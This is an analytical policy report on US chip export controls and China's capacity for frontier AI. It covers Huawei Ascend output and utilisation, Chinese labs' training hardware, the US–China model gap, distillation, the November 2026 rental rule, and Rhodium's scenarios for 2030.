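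The two sides disagree partly because they have different products in mind. Blocking a product that Chinese companies can almost make gives them customers and does China little harm. If they are a decade away from making the product, blocking it does China a great deal of harm and helps Chinese suppliers only much later. The least effective combination for the United States is to block finished chips but sell the machines for making them, because Chinese fabs then get a protected market and the means to supply it. This is close to what happened in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese fabs bought large numbers of ASML machines.

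Repeated policy changes weaken both strategies. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments traditionally changed export controls in response to security risks, not as bargaining chips. Since 2025 Washington has banned and then allowed the H20, and has used restrictions on design software in trade talks. A Chinese company that expects another reversal has reason to prepare a domestic alternative even while it can buy the foreign product. But each relaxation also gives China access to some of what the United States had meant to deny it.

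### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful study would track Chinese suppliers' market share for several years before and after the controls, comparing products that are about equally hard to make but face different restrictions. If the share rose faster for restricted products than for similar unrestricted ones, that would be evidence that controls speed up substitution. If both rose at the same rate, industrial policy and ordinary learning would be better explanations. The comparison would also have to include products that buyers expected Washington to restrict next, to capture the effect of the threat.

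Chinese companies' purchases when both governments let them choose freely would also be useful evidence. If they went back to Nvidia and Applied Materials, continued sales could plausibly keep them dependent, but if they stayed with Huawei and Naura, the restrictions would have caused a change that later sales cannot undo. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that they would go back, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand.

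Sales outside China would show whether the Chinese substitutes can compete. A toolmaker can win orders at home because a rule requires half of a fab's new equipment to be Chinese, but a fab in Malaysia or Germany is not bound by it. If Chinese tools and memory sold well abroad at normal prices, the restrictions would have helped create lasting competitors, as the critics fear. If they sold only in China, where buyers have fewer choices, that would support the case for denial.

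## Can China sustain frontier AI research with the hardware it can get?

Chinese laboratories can probably stay within about a year of the best American models in the near term, but with fewer experiments, slower releases and less capacity to serve users. Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips would be enough for a few training runs on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025. But Chinese laboratories have so far relied heavily on Nvidia chips for training, and the US rule of November 2026 threatens their access to the ones they rent abroad.

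### Where the computing power goes

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. This takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4 had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 150 times as many.

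Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at problems such as coding tasks, a program scores each attempt, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the work is generating these attempts, which requires fast memory, so Nvidia's H20 suits it despite the chip's slow arithmetic.

Researchers also run many experiments before a large training run to find out which designs and data work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* mentions DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 for about $6 million, but that figure covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, mostly on research and experiments rather than on the final training of released models.

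Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training it. V3 would therefore need as much computation to process 44 trillion tokens for users as it needed for pretraining. According to Global Times, over 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. If V3 served all of them, it would reach that total at an average of about 63,000 tokens per person, the length of a short novel.

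A chip shortage can affect users before it stops training. In July 2025 the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model and within days acknowledged complaints that it was slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Both companies publish their models' parameters, so foreign companies with more chips can run the models too. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares chips to production lines. A factory with only a few lines can make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or serve a large market.

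### One large training run on Huawei chips

An AI chip rarely runs at its full rated speed because it has to wait for data from memory and other chips. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves on useful arithmetic.

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it does 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.1 × 10²¹. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 160,000 H100s to finish in 90 days, or twice as many at 20% utilisation.

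Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured utilisation on Huawei's Ascend 910C while post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model (post-training is any training after the main pretraining run). Utilisation was 11.67% with the standard open-source software and 34.22% after they optimised the software (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). The table compares the number of chips needed with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents.

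| Utilisation | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 160,000 | 18% |
| 34%, optimised Ascend software | 190,000 | 22% |
| 20% | 325,000 | 37% |
| 12%, standard Ascend software | 560,000 | 63% |

Half of Huawei's chips in this estimate are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training. The rest equal about 500,000 H100s, and one training run at 34% utilisation would use 38% of that capacity for three months.

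The chips would then be free for another run, so a single laboratory with priority access to Huawei's output could train a model of this size. But if DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each started such a run at the same time, they would need 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei makes in a year and would leave none for experiments or users. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's would need at least 1.6 million.

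Chips scattered among many owners are also of little use for a single training run. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. At 34% utilisation, the cluster could repeat V3's pretraining in a day and a half, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven months. DeepSeek could shorten this by doing more of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

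### Failures on Ascend chips, and the role of software

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software platform, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both platforms supply kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation in a model, and tools that coordinate the work of many chips.

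*SLAI T-Rex* shows how software can waste a chip's speed. Before the engineers optimised the software, the chips spent 52% of their working time on communication. Sparse attention, in which the model looks up the relevant earlier parts of a text, took about a quarter of the rest. The chips' arithmetic units were busy more than 90% of the time during ordinary matrix multiplication, but only about 10% during sparse attention, because the chips were mostly moving data. The engineers rewrote kernels and divided the work differently, which nearly tripled the performance of the same hardware.

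Results from a small cluster may not carry over to a large one. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That cluster has less than 1% of the computing power needed for a run like Grok 4's. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 380,000 Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to 190,000 H100s, has one about every seven minutes. The software has to notice each failure, replace the chip and resume the run without losing much work.

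Ascend chips can handle complete training runs at a moderate scale. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of them at 30% utilisation. But the following June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were doing well at running models and still struggling with training.

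Running models on Ascend chips takes extra software work too. Developers often use vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which has a separate version for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that this version had only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that its features varied between releases.

DeepSeek is helping to improve Huawei's software. In September 2026 it published versions of its tools for arithmetic and for communication between chips that run on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also supports TileLang, a language for writing kernels that run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that DeepSeek measured the communication tool's performance on a hand-tuned experimental setup, so the results do not show how fast a full training run would be. Epoch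 AI thinks such work could start a virtuous circle in which laboratories find problems in Huawei's CANN software and Huawei fixes them in that software and in its next chips.

### Which chips Chinese laboratories train on

Few Chinese laboratories have said which chips they use to train their latest models.

| Model | Training hardware | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | DeepSeek's technical report |
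| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | not disclosed, probably Nvidia | outside inference |
| DeepSeek-V5, planned | Huawei Ascend 950 | press reports |
| Moonshot's Kimi models | rented chips, preferably abroad | anonymous source |
| Alibaba's recent Qwen models | data centres in Southeast Asia | Carnegie Endowment |
| Alibaba's next Qwen models | Alibaba's own T-Head chips | chief executive, in press reports |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5, delayed | probably some rented chips | inference from an anonymous source |

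DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei chips, but it may not have been trained on them. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tested its method for spreading the model over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend hardware. According to TrendForce, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run V4 from the day of its release. Neither fact shows which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining. Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4* says the technical report does not specify them and infers that they were Nvidia's, because Nvidia's CUDA software is more mature. The inference is plausible, but CUDA's maturity is weak evidence for it.

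For V5, DeepSeek plans to use Ascend chips in training as well, according to a Chinese newspaper report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to happen in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* reports that tests were still under way and that pretraining could begin at the end of 2026 at the earliest. It adds that Huawei intends to give DeepSeek most of the early supply of its next chip, the 960DT. That would leave fewer chips for DeepSeek's Chinese rivals.

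Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next Qwen models were training on the company's own chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head shipped about 405,000 chips between January 2025 and June 2026. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 61,000 H100s, well under half of what a training run like Grok 4's needs. Newer T-Head chips may be faster, but Alibaba will probably also need its stock of Nvidia chips.

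There is little public evidence about Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The company said in 2025 that its GLM-4.5 could run on eight Nvidia H20s, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, but this is about running the model, not training it. Zhipu also works with Huawei on Ascend systems. A person familiar with its plans told Reuters that the new limits on rented computing power could delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that Zhipu was counting on some foreign chips.

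Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry a "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle these chips. If DePue's analysis is right, several laboratories have depended on foreign hardware newer than anything they could legally import.

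### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones across many tests. It uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so the article suggests adding about two months to the gap.

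The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so the 18-point difference is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

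Other measures show a much smaller gap. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the leading American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the leading Chinese one had 1,464. Stanford's AI Index puts the difference at 2.7%, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), but the percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means people should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Arena mostly tests whether people like an answer, and two models can please users about equally while differing a lot on hard technical work. Heffernan reports that American and British evaluators found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cybersecurity.

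These differences help explain why experts disagree about how Chinese AI models compare. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models but far behind in chips. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* says that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

### How the model gap can be smaller than the hardware gap

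Figures from IFP, an American think tank, suggest that even a large hardware advantage translates into a fairly short lead. According to IFP, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months.

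IFP attributes most of the difference between 13 months and the observed gap to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. It estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation shortens the gap by about six and a half months. The estimate is rough, and the scale of copying is in dispute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

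American companies now make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But ChinaTalk notes that users can still see a coding model's actions, and a developer can check copied code by running tests. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data.

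Efficient methods also help. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network instead of using all of it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek combined this design with other changes that cut the cost of training and serving. Zhipu claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times that size.

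Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to save computing power, but they will not necessarily find more efficient methods than their American rivals. Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that laboratories with more chips can test more ideas, and American companies can copy the methods that Chinese laboratories publish. Efficiency can thus explain how a Chinese laboratory trains a good model with little computing power, but not why the gap between the two countries would stay small.

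The hardware gap is also smaller than Chinese chip production suggests, because Chinese laboratories can rent foreign chips. In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provided about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies for the most advanced training. Rented chips made up only about a fifth of all Chinese computing power, but they are in large clusters, which matter most for pretraining.

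### How the laboratories responded to the November rule

Moonshot appears to be the most exposed. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. Its next model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

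Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The model was already late, partly because of defences against distillation, and the new rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that these defences will slow updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips will mainly affect pretraining.

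Large technology companies can cope with a chip shortage better than smaller AI developers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly have large stocks of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best Chinese ones, although Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to attract investors, so a long delay could threaten their funding as well as their research.

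Companies that build applications on existing models should be affected much less, because most of them do not train their own. Chinese chips are also most useful for this kind of work. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the performance gap could last for quite some time, but that China could still match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap.

ChinaTalk models how much the rule would slow the growth of China's large clusters. By the end of 2028, for every 10% of rented computing power that the rule actually stops, Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power a little over a month later. Stopping half of it would delay them by five to six months. Model quality could be delayed less than computing power if distillation continues.

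The rule's effect depends on enforcement. It exempts recommendation systems, and ByteDance, which runs some of the largest, could try to label other work as recommendation. Intermediaries can hide their customers, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks they may offer chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

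Chinese chips will probably replace some of the lost supply. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise without any growth in Chinese output. For example, if Chinese companies kept supplying 1.6 million chips while foreign supply fell from 2.4 million to 180,000, the Chinese share would rise from 40% to about 90%. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

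### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modelled how two American policies would affect China's access to computing power. It divided all the AI computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, including from chips they rent.

Under strict enforcement, the US government blocks remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200 exports to China. Under the transactional policy, it lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Both scenarios assume that it closes unregulated channels.

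| US computing power relative to China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. In 2030, if Chinese production is weak, Chinese firms would have 20 units of computing power for every 100 in the United States under the transactional policy and 6 under strict enforcement. If production is strong, they would have 33 and 20. Assuming the American total stays the same, strict enforcement would reduce China's supply by about 13 or 14 units in either case, which is most of the supply if production is weak and less than half if it is strong.

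Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others object that strict controls would speed up Chinese production. If so, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and the transactional policy with weak Chinese production. The American lead in 2030 is fivefold in both scenarios, so strict enforcement would give the US a larger lead in 2027 but no advantage by 2030. Their objection fails if Chinese production depends mainly on machines and memory that Chinese firms cannot get, however much they want to replace Nvidia.

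The value of a larger lead in 2027 depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think AI may soon be able to develop its successors without human help, and that whoever achieves this first could gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang's side regards self-improvement as part of ordinary progress, which makes the position in 2030 and Nvidia's lost sales more important. Rhodium says AI systems cannot yet build their successors on their own, though they may be getting close.

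Other estimates of the American advantage differ from Rhodium's. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it at between 9 and 12 to 1, and IFP puts it at 16 to 1 for the leading laboratories. The estimates differ partly because Rhodium counts all computing power in the United States, including chips that serve customers abroad, and not just the chips available to AI laboratories. Smuggling makes any estimate for China more uncertain.

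Rhodium considers a muddled path between its two scenarios most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. Even full enforcement might change the gap between US and Chinese models less than the hardware ratios suggest. Doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 would widen the gap by a little over three months, by IFP's estimate.
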